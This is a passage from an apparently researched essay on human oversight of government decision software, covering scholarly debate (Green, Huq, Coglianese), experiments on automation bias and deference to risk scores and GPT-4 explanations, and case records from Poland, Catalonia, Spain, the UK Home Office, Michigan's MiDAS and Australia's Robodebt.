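2. The agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can do most of the work, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, humans should decide alone. In the mixed cases humans should also decide alone, unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them.
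3. If people and software are going to work together, the agency tests whether they do so successfully. It can start with laboratory experiments on members of the public, and then study the officials who would use the system. It must also plan how to monitor them after launch, for instance by checking whether overrides differ by race.
4. The agency publishes its justification and waits for approval from the public or a democratically accountable body.

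Green's local model for the last step is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The council discusses the department's report at a public meeting before it decides.

Canada's directive resembles the first half of this process, but neither its questionnaire nor its peer review requires an experiment to test whether officers can catch the software's errors. Green's version would make the agency's leaders defend their choice in advance, while the system is still easy to reject.

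The democratic step is less convincing for national governments. Green suggests that state and federal agencies in the US follow the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how its final rule responds to them. The agency has to consult the public but can go ahead over its objections. A council vote could also give false assurance if the council can't assess the evidence. And someone whom an approved system wrongly refuses still needs a way to get her case corrected.

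### A good decision, whoever makes it

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, agrees with Green that the main remedy for bad software is better software, but goes further and denies that people have a general right to a human decision. His argument covers decisions that governments make in large numbers and have enough past data on, including many about welfare and bail. It excludes decisions with an ethical component, which Huq thought machines could not make for the foreseeable future.

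With that exception, Huq and Binns are closer than they first appear, because both would keep moral judgements with humans. They may still disagree about which decisions involve such judgements, and routine work can raise ethical questions, as when someone misses an appointment. Huq's argument would also cover more decisions if language models can apply open-ended legal standards well. *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), an essay by the law professor Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, endorses Huq's analysis and notes that a version of ChatGPT had passed the US bar exam a year earlier.

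Huq replies to each of the main arguments for human review. On dignity, Huq argues that being judged by another person can be humiliating, because a powerful stranger looks over the claimant's failings, classifies her in a few minutes and may dislike her. She might prefer an impersonal machine. On individual treatment, Huq says that officials also rely on generalisations, and that designers can build software that considers evidence about the individual. On giving reasons, Huq notes that governments often act without explaining themselves, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case.

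The point about reasons is the weakest of these. If governments often fail to explain their decisions to people, that could be a fault to correct rather than a reason to expect less. Huq accepts that existing practice is only a rough guide to what matters morally.

Huq's most important reply is that we shouldn't design a system around one case like Catherine Taylor's, in which a human did help, because people whom the software rightly refused can also appeal. The people who appeal may be those who are richer or better informed, not those who were wrongly refused, and a reviewer can't easily tell an honest story from a false one.

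An invented example shows how this could happen. Software refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. Of the people wrongly refused, 20 appeal, as do 100 of the 950 rightly refused. Reviewers decide 80% of the appeals in each group correctly. They correct 16 wrong refusals but also overturn 20 correct ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 54. With this mix of appeals, reviewers would have to decide more than five in six correctly to reduce the number of wrong decisions.

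The result in this example also depends on counting every error equally. The appeals get 16 people the benefits that the law entitles them to, but they also lead to 20 undeserved awards. Someone who thinks it is much worse to leave an eligible family without housing than to house an ineligible one will consider the appeals worthwhile. Huq replies that mistakes in a person's favor have victims too, because money for housing is limited and a mistaken release on bail can lead to a violent crime. Weighing the two kinds of error requires a moral judgment as well as a count.

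Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court, instead of a right to a human decision. Huq uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians, who call a forecast calibrated if, say, the events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves the details for later work.

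In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq describes this as a claim to a well-calibrated instrument more than to a correct decision. A complaint would therefore lead to an examination of the system's overall performance, which could help many people who never complained. Huq favours audits for the same reason. But an audit finding that 2% of background checks confuse one person with another doesn't by itself get Taylor her housing. Huq argues that an error alone doesn't prove that the state has wronged someone, since criminal courts also accept some risk of convicting the innocent. That comparison is limited, because people convicted of crimes can usually appeal.

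Coglianese and Alicia Lai reach a similar position in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022) by looking at how officials perform now. They describe human decision-making as an algorithm too, and one that is often opaque and unreliable. They ask "what will work better: human algorithms or digital ones." In their view, software doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it makes better decisions than officials already do.

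*Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) collects evidence that the present standard of human decisions is low. Tired people forget things and react slowly. Officials look for information that confirms what they already believe. Judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race, and the outcome of a claim for US disability benefits can depend heavily on which official handles it. According to one estimate the paper cites, replacing judges' bail predictions with an algorithm's could cut jailing by up to 42% with no increase in crime. Coglianese and Lai add that it may be easier to fix one faulty algorithm than to retrain many officials, though a fault in a shared algorithm can affect every claimant until somebody finds it.

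They do not recommend automating everything. An agency should consider it only if four conditions are reasonably well met:

- It has the money, expertise and computing power to build the system and oversee it.
- It can state the goal precisely enough to express it in mathematics, including any trade-off between accuracy and fairness.
- It has plenty of relevant data.
- The data match the people to whom the system will apply, even as circumstances change.

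It should then compare the proposed system with current practice on measures such as accuracy, speed, cost, consistency, and effects on users and society. If people now wait hours on the phone, an imperfect chatbot might be an improvement. A few more misdirected letters might be acceptable if mail sorting becomes much cheaper, but accepting more errors to save money would be reckless when spotting dangers on an oil rig.

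A defender of individual justice is likely to object to the requirement for a precise goal. An agency can specify in advance how to trade accuracy against equal treatment of groups, but listing every good excuse is much harder. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more generally to the comparison between humans and machines. They argue that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations, so evidence that humans decide badly is not enough to show that machines would do better.

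Coglianese and Lai suggest that due process might eventually require governments to use algorithms where they are fairer and more consistent than officials. In a 2024 essay, Coglianese writes that people may one day demand a right to have a machine decide their cases. A claimant would then object that an official had decided her case when better software was available, which is the reverse of the usual complaint.

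### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute comes down to four questions, three of them mainly factual.

One disagreement is over whether reviewers defer to software. Most arguments for review as a safeguard fail if officials approve nearly everything without thinking. Green believes that deference is a serious and persistent problem. Huq was less sure in 2020 and found no strong evidence yet of automation bias with machine learning. Huq's argument doesn't depend on that bias, because it concerns reviewers who intervene and get it wrong. Reviewers who always deferred would waste money but add no errors.

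It therefore also matters whether overrides improve decisions, and showing that reviewers often override the system would not answer Green's argument. If overrides usually correct more errors than they introduce, Huq's case against individual review is much weaker. If they usually introduce more than they correct, defenders of review will have to argue that a hearing is worth some loss of accuracy.

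Bad results might also come from badly designed review. Green accepts that how much review could improve is an open question, and mentions having officials make a preliminary decision before they see the software's. If better design worked, it would undermine the claim that people can't review these decisions well, and strengthen the case for laws that specify how officials must review them. Green's objection that review can make an unjust system look acceptable would still apply.

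Human review may also have political value apart from accuracy, because a government that needs people to carry out its decisions spends more to act and may meet refusals. Huq accepts that human decisions can spread authority and leave room to question those in charge, but regards this as a reason to keep humans in particular institutions, not to give every individual a right to a human decision. Coglianese and Lai count it as an advantage that software may carry out its instructions more faithfully than officials do, but how much of an advantage this is depends on who gives the instructions.

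## What experiments show about deference

To find out whether people defer to software, an experimenter has to know when the software is wrong. Participants usually judge a series of cases, some with a recommendation and some without, and the experimenter ensures that some of the recommendations are wrong. The cases without advice provide a baseline, because people sometimes make the same mistakes unaided. If 30% of participants refuse a valid claim without advice, and 55% refuse it when the software recommends refusal, the advice has raised the error rate by 25 percentage points. An office can seldom make this comparison from its own records, because they don't show what its officials would have decided alone.

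Psychologists first studied the problem in cockpits and control rooms. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Students with the computer noticed only 59% of the events it failed to report, compared with 97% among those without it. When the computer recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

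Officials in a benefits office can make the same two kinds of error as students who watched dials in 1990s experiments. They can overlook a problem because the software did not flag it, or take a wrong step because the software recommended it. The students' error rates, however, don't carry over to a benefits office.

### Stereotypes and selective adherence

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands that came closer to an official's work. Participants made a decision about teachers' jobs using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted the prediction. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

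In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches what people already believe is called selective adherence, and it was about as strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

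The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They did not favour the algorithm over the expert either, and they showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it. Civil servants might also be generally more careful than other people, or better at recognising what a survey is about.

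In these experiments, people didn't trust an algorithm more than a human expert. But people who gave too much weight to both kinds of advice would produce the same result. A claimant needs the official to notice wrong advice whoever gave it, and this comparison doesn't test that.

*Just Like I Thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found similarly selective trust among Dutch police officers, who followed a mock predictive policing system when its recommendations matched their own professional judgement. An officer who already favours an option has a reason to choose it, so this need not be a bias. It becomes a problem if a matching recommendation stops the officer from looking further.

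### Risk scores in court

Ben Green, the critic of human oversight policies, had earlier run experiments with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read short profiles of criminal defendants and predicted how likely each was to be arrested or miss a court date if released before trial. One group also saw a risk score for each defendant.

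The participants departed from the score often enough to predict less accurately than the score alone, and they could not tell how accurate either they or the software had been. When the score was higher than the prediction they would have made unaided, it pulled their predictions up about 26% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. This form of selective adherence can make decisions more unequal even if the score itself treats both groups alike.

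*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports a later experiment in which 2,140 people made decisions as well as predictions. Seeing scores made participants give more weight to risk relative to other considerations. In the part about government loans, this shift reduced the aid they awarded by 8.3%. So a score can change a decision even when no one defers to it in the ordinary sense. An official might disagree with the score and still come to see the decision as mainly about risk.

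None of these participants were judges, who have training, colleagues and a reputation to protect. The experiments are better evidence of how a score can affect judgement than of how much it affects decisions in court.

### Professionals who mostly ignored the software

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. Professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had performed well.

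A control group of 460 professionals decided without advice from a model. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

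The advice had little influence on individual choices. Even when the software's overall grade favoured an applicant by two points, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the software. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

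But this weak influence still changed which applicants did well. Professionals without software favoured women, those using the fair model favoured neither sex, and those using the generic model favoured men. The generic model also made choices less favourable to Italians. Reviewers who often disagree with a biased system can therefore still pass on some of its bias, and an office that tracked only how often they disagreed would not notice.

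The evidence on selective adherence is mixed here too. The professionals' previously stated preferences affected their choices about equally with and without software, so the software did not strengthen their prejudices. According to the paper's conclusion, however, they followed the generic model more often when its recommendations matched their preferences.

The Commission's summaries emphasise different parts of the result. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab (2025) wrote that they were "just as likely to follow advice" from a system whether or not its makers had designed it to be fair. Both are accurate, but someone who read only the later one could easily take it as evidence of deference.

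Some of the professionals' reluctance may have been sensible. The models used only the few facts about the applicants that the professionals could also see. In follow-up interviews, participants complained that they had no feedback on whether they or the software had been right. The researchers measured the models' accuracy at 85–92% but did not use a separate test set, so the true figure may be lower.

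Distrust can also come from seeing an algorithm make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts before choosing between it and a human forecaster. Those who watched were less likely to choose the algorithm, even when they had seen it do better than the human. Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants usually gave advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm, though experienced professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did.

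Other professionals have followed wrong advice much more readily. The EDPS, the EU institutions' data protection supervisor, cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was AI. According to Dratsch and colleagues, who published it in 2023, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. (The gap includes the help that right suggestions gave as well as the harm from wrong ones.)

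The type of task may explain part of the contrast. Mammograms are hard to read, so an unsure radiologist has good reason to want a second opinion, whereas most people already have views about whom they would hire. If the task does matter, a legislature cannot assume one general level of deference for officials, because an official who is confident about who deserves a discretionary grant may be much less sure about a fraud score.

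### Language models that give reasons

Unlike older risk scores, language models can accompany a recommendation with a paragraph of fluent reasons. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, September 2026) reported that such reasons led 228 "experienced evaluators" to accept wrong recommendations in an experiment. The original paper on the experiment supports a more limited conclusion, and most of the evaluators were students.

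For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. They recruited 72 of its staff, reviewers and affiliates, along with 156 students, to screen 48 real entries to a health equity competition. Evaluators passed or rejected each entry under a countdown of two and a half minutes. They judged some entries alone and others with a GPT-4 recommendation, given with or without reasons.

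The table shows how often evaluators' decisions matched GPT-4's. In the first column they had not seen its recommendation, so any agreement is coincidental.

| What GPT-4 recommended | No advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |
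| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the rise in agreement came from the recommendation itself. Adding reasons raised overall agreement by only two points, but it made a clear difference when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a matter of judgement. Evaluators agreed with few of these rejections when they decided alone, but with more than half when they saw the reasons. Staff and reviewers responded to the rejections much as the students did.

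Evaluators could check a factual claim against the application, and when GPT-4 gave reasons for a factual rejection, those who clicked around the page more were more likely to overrule it. A claim that a project isn't innovative enough is harder to check. GPT-4's rejections weren't especially well founded, because Lane and colleagues set its pass mark to reject more than half the entries, as the organisers wanted, and describe the threshold as somewhat arbitrary.

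Agreement alone doesn't show that evaluators made worse decisions. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a later version covering 3,002 decisions, that evaluators did better with either kind of advice than with none, and that reasons brought no further improvement. In the revision that Wright quotes, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not, because evaluators rejected more entries that an independent panel of experts would have kept. The versions therefore differ on whether advice with reasons is better than no advice, but in both, reasons increased compliance without making decisions better than bare advice did.

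The evaluators were not officials, and they were judging a competition, which no entrant has a legal right to win. The closest government equivalent is probably discretionary funding, such as the nursing scholarships for which the US health department planned to have software score essays first. A benefit decision that depends on documented income is more like the factual criteria, where reasons made no difference.

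### Why people follow wrong advice

People check answers less when checking is harder or less rewarding. Ars Technica's *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot helped people with reasoning problems but was often wrong. Small payments and immediate feedback for right answers made participants 19 percentage points more likely to overrule a wrong answer, while a 30-second timer made them 12 points less likely to do so. In another experiment, people with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without it, even though it was wrong half the time.

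This also helps show why explanations often fail to make people more critical. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Stanford researchers reduced overreliance by changing how much effort it took to engage with an explanation and how much people gained from doing so. A busy reviewer has little reason to read an explanation that takes as long to check as the case itself.

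Officials may also fear trouble if they override advice that turns out to be right. But having to answer for one's decisions doesn't always encourage deference. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students using an automated aid made fewer errors if they expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. The effect seems to depend on what people have to justify. An office that requires written reasons only for disagreeing with the software makes it safer for officials to agree.

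Some people follow software because they would rather not know what is wrong with it. In the experiment behind *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers for a real lender, with an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or borrowers who weren't white, participants were more likely to override it. But according to the D^3 Institute at Harvard, only about 45% chose to see the explanations, while about 80% chose to see the risk scores. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment sought the predictions but avoided the explanations. Automation bias seems the wrong term for this, because these people weren't overestimating the machine. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed likewise put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair.

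Reviewers also find it harder to stay alert if the software is rarely wrong. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that more reliable systems can make it more expensive to motivate reviewers. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes per file. If one output in ten is wrong, a reviewer finds an error about every 100 minutes. If one in 200 is wrong, she finds one about every 33 hours, and a colleague who skips the checks will look just as good for most of the week.

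People also get worse at spotting things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for objects in cluttered images, as baggage screeners do. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Experiments on deference usually include far more errors than a working system should make, because otherwise a session would produce too few to analyse. They may therefore underestimate how often reviewers miss an error when errors are rare.

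Finally, an explanation can persuade people of something false. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), participants decided which patients to refer with help from models that were right 80% of the time. They agreed with 77% of the wrong predictions when they saw no explanation, and with 92% when they also saw which features had mattered most. The EDPS cites a similar study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that deceptive explanations changed people's minds about misinformation more often than honest ones.

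Explanations can also help people resist automated recommendations, as in the loan experiment, where the explanation revealed a specific defect that participants could recognise and object to. But when GPT-4 rejected a project on a matter of judgement, its reasons gave evaluators an argument for agreeing and little they could check. Laws that require an explanation seldom distinguish between these two kinds, so an agency could comply with either.

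### What a laboratory leaves out

Participants in experiments have no manager pressing them to follow the software and cannot lose a promotion. Sessions in the MIT Solve experiment lasted 60 to 90 minutes, while an official may have the same queue every day for years, with managers who count completed cases. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that scarce time, productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational for officials to rely on software, whatever their psychology. When Poland used software to sort unemployed people into categories, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, according to the EDPS.

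Short experiments also have trouble capturing habits. Spatola reports from his own research that people came to rely more on software that gave direct answers than on software that helped them deliberate, and later missed even obvious errors. In an experiment at MIT, 67 people judged whether news items were real over four weeks, sometimes with a chatbot's help. They were 21% more accurate with the chatbot, according to the MIT Media Lab. But MIT News reports that by the fourth week their unaided performance on new items had fallen 15 percentage points below where it started. If something similar happens to officials, testing them when the software is new would overstate how well they will review its decisions a few years later. A four-week study of news items is weak evidence about tax officials who use a system for years, though, and those officials also have time to learn where it tends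 to go wrong.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, call for research on these biases together with the organisational and institutional problems they can cause. Such research would also have to account for what officials learn by talking to the people affected, as Austria's job advisers did in their interviews. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, the professionals could not question the applicants.

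## What records from government offices show

Office records cover officials doing their actual jobs, with queues and managers, but most show at best how often officials overrode the software. We can't interpret a low override rate without knowing how accurate the software was and what officials risked by disagreeing with it. The available cases are also not a fair sample, because records are often published only after a scandal or a lawsuit.

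### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers into a computer. The software gave each answer between 0 and 8 points, and the total determined the profile. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from a Berlin research institute, explains that the questions sounded open but had fixed answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work, for example, had 22 possible answers. About 2% of people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III, whose members could apply for very little help.

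The system was meant to advise clerks, who were supposed to make the final decision. Clerks changed only about 0.6% of profiles, according to the figure critics usually cite. The quality of the software can't explain such a low rate. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the system failed basic methodological standards. The data on unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of their results.

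GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job centre staff called the tool useless in their everyday work. Some of them must have kept accepting its profiles anyway, so excessive trust in the tool doesn't explain well why staff accepted them either.

A more likely reason is how the job centres ran the system. According to HIIG, the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile, and the EDPS reported that some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Unemployed people were also in a poor position to object. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how the ministry advised clerks to hide the questionnaire and its standard answers from them to prevent cheating. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, studied the system using statistics from 100 labour offices. Its notice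 about the study, *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2016), recommends giving people a way to appeal against their profile.

The override rate also leaves out any clerks who disagreed by choosing answers that produced the profile they wanted. GISWatch reports that many clerks treated the computer as the final decision-maker, but others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to suit the unemployed person. A clerk who thought a man belonged in profile II could choose the answers that put him there and then accept the result, which the office would count as agreement. Clerks were therefore somewhat less passive than the 0.6% suggests, though nobody knows by how much. A later study by Sztandar-Sztanderska still found that staff relied too much on the algorithm's advice, according to *Human in the loop*, the Austrian Academy of Sciences' announcement of a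 seminar on the study.

Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the profiling law in 2018, and the government dropped the system a year later. The court objected to how the government had set up the data processing, so its ruling does not settle whether the clerks' review was real.

### Risk scores in Catalan prisons

Near-total agreement is harder to interpret when the software works reasonably well. Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi, a tool that estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, among other risks. Staff interview each prisoner every six months and enter their findings, and the program rates the risk as low, medium or high. Officials take the rating into account when they decide on parole, temporary release and transfers. About 750 people use the tool every day, and around 100 of them are "validators", who decide whether the rating fits the information their colleagues entered.

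Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that validators reach the same result as the RisCanvi algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more" (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). He gave this estimate in an interview, and the department has not published a count to support it.

The accuracy figures that AlgorithmWatch found come from a single official report, published in 2014. The tool rated 77% of the prisoners who reoffended as medium or high risk (its sensitivity) and 57% of those who did not reoffend as low risk (its specificity). An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of the prisoners rated medium or high risk did not reoffend. These figures are consistent if about 11% of the prisoners reoffended.

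The rating would have been wrong for about 408 of every 1,000 prisoners. About 383 had a medium or high rating but did not reoffend, and 25 had a low rating but did. Validators who change at most 50 ratings in 1,000 can correct no more than about an eighth of these errors.

That calculation is harsh on the validators, because many of the 408 ratings were not mistakes anyone could have noticed. If a prisoner has a 30% chance of reoffending and then doesn't, a medium rating may still have been right. The evidence is also thin. Eticas, which audits algorithms, notes that the report's detailed information on RisCanvi covers only 410 prisoners, who had been on temporary release in 2010. The department has updated the tool since then.

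There is some evidence that the validators are right to agree so often. Research by Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist in Barcelona, found that RisCanvi is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. An expert who often departed from its ratings might do no better. But validators who approved every rating without looking would agree about as often. Camps confirmed that nobody outside the department had audited the tool in its first eleven years.

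An agreement rate also leaves out the assessments that staff never made. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports on 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022. Staff had no valid risk assessment to defer to for 5,785 of them (79%) at the time of the incident, because they had not done one or the last one was more than six months old.

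### Domestic violence cases in Spain

Spanish police use another tool, VioGén, to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer asks her a series of questions and enters her answers into the software, which returns a score from no risk to extreme risk. The police choose protective measures to match, from occasional discreet checks on her at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest.

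Spanish police officers keep the risk score assigned by the VioGén software in about 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* takes this figure from a 2014 study. Officials gave the same figure for a New York Times investigation, which The Star published as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure also appears in Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, which describes an audit that the group began in 2021 without access to the system. Officers may have kept the score at the same rate for a decade, or the later sources may be repeating the old measurement.

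According to Spanish interior ministry figures cited in the investigation, about 8% of the women VioGén scored as negligible risk and 14% of those it scored as low risk reported further harm. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that 55 of the women had negligible or low scores.

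The review looked only at women who had died, so it doesn't show that VioGén is wrong more than half the time. If most women who report violence get low scores, most of the deaths could come from that group even if the tool ranks women's risks fairly well. The review's total also doesn't show how many of the 55 officers had evidence that pointed to a higher risk. Those cases would best show whether deference to the tool led to deaths.

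Officers could be reluctant to raise a score, even though doing so looks cautious, because it commits a police station to more protection, which takes staff. The women are seldom able to object. Only 35% of those Eticas interviewed knew their score. In January 2025 the government announced a major overhaul of the programme, after officials had faced questions about how well it worked, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

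### The Home Office's accept and reject buttons

Some of the best UK evidence concerns what officials see on their screens. Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) is a Home Office tool that recommends what immigration officials should do next about a person without immigration status. Its recommendations cover matters such as removal from the country, bail conditions and access to benefits. It applies rules that staff wrote and does not use machine learning. The Home Office describes it as a way to digitise workflow and save staff from searching for their next case, according to an Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) decision on a freedom of information dispute.

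Home Office caseworkers must accept or reject each recommendation, according to training materials that the department disclosed. Privacy International, a campaign group, cites these materials in a complaint, *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025). Caseworkers have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. For removals, they pick a reason from a menu and can add a comment. Under several sets of rules, they also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues in *Automating the hostile environment* that targets and backlogs make it tempting to accept, which is the easier option.

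The Home Office asked caseworkers for a reason only when they rejected a recommendation, so rejecting one took more effort than accepting it. According to its training materials, the reasons help it find faults in the rules and the data, and it would learn little about either from acceptances. The menu of reasons seems to have served this purpose poorly. An internal evaluation found that users chose "not listed" disproportionately often, and it recommended changing the options.

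According to the same evaluation, staff accepted more recommendations than they had under the previous way of working. The Home Office released only a redacted summary, and Privacy International quotes no figure from it. Acceptance could have risen because the screen nudged staff to accept, or because the tool picked more suitable cases than the old searches did.

The Home Office used a second tool in its quarterly reviews of people who wear GPS ankle tags on immigration bail. The tool gave each person a harm score, which set a minimum period on the ankle tag, and then recommended either keeping the tag or switching to a handheld tracker with a fingerprint scanner. The outcomes of these reviews give a rough indication of how often the Home Office accepted the recommendations. Between May and August 2023 it carried out 1,768 reviews and ended tracking altogether in 0.9% of them, or about 16.

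Privacy International treats this as evidence of defective oversight. The figure leaves out people whom officials kept on an ankle tag or moved to a handheld tracker against the tool's recommendation, so it is not an override rate. It is also unknown how many of the 1,768 no longer needed tracking. The design of the review is stronger evidence. Officials were supposed to consider whether the person should be tracked at all, but the tool could not recommend an end to tracking, the review forms had no standard section for it, and their ready-made text stated that the tool had already considered whether tracking was proportionate.

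In a second check, a quality reviewer could send a case back to be changed if the caseworker had decided to move someone to the handheld tracker, but only gave feedback if the caseworker had kept the person on the ankle tag. Caseworkers who wanted to avoid extra work therefore had a reason to keep people on the tag, whatever the tool recommended.

The Home Office said it stopped using the tag tool in August 2023 because it lacked evidence that the tool saved effort, but a letter it sent in May 2024 referred to an automated recommendation in a person's case. Computer Weekly reports that Privacy International filed its complaint about both tools with the ICO on 18 August 2025. The group chose evidence that supported its complaint, but the facts about the screens come largely from the Home Office's own documents.

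### Michigan and Australia, where agencies removed the official

A few agencies removed officials from a process that had previously involved them. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that searched benefit claims for signs of fraud. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. They then had to repay the sum in question, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. Many people never saw the questionnaire because it went to an online account they no longer used.

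The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015 and later reviewed its decisions. The results, which it published in 2017, allow a rare comparison:

| How the agency had found fraud | Cases reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

(An error rate of 93% is also often quoted for MiDAS. It comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 of the fully automated cases.)

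The gap of 41 percentage points is weaker evidence for human involvement than it looks, because the two groups were not alike. Cases tended to go through automatically when the claimant had not replied, so officials were more often involved in cases with a reply. A reply could clear up an innocent discrepancy, and some of the improvement may be due to hearing from the claimant rather than to the official's judgement. The two are hard to separate in practice, since someone has to read the reply.

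The second row also suggests that having a human reviewer isn't enough. Officials had been involved in these cases, and the agency still wrongly accused more than four people in every ten. "Some human involvement" could cover a wide range of work, because the agency didn't publish how long its staff spent on a case or what they examined. Claimants sued over the false accusations, and the state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million.

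Australia's Robodebt scheme removed officials from a similar task. The government had long checked the income that benefit claimants reported against their tax records. Officials investigated some of the mismatches, asking employers for payslips if necessary, and handled about 20,000 cases a year. From 2016, software contacted people and calculated the debts. At its peak, the scheme started about 20,000 cases a week.

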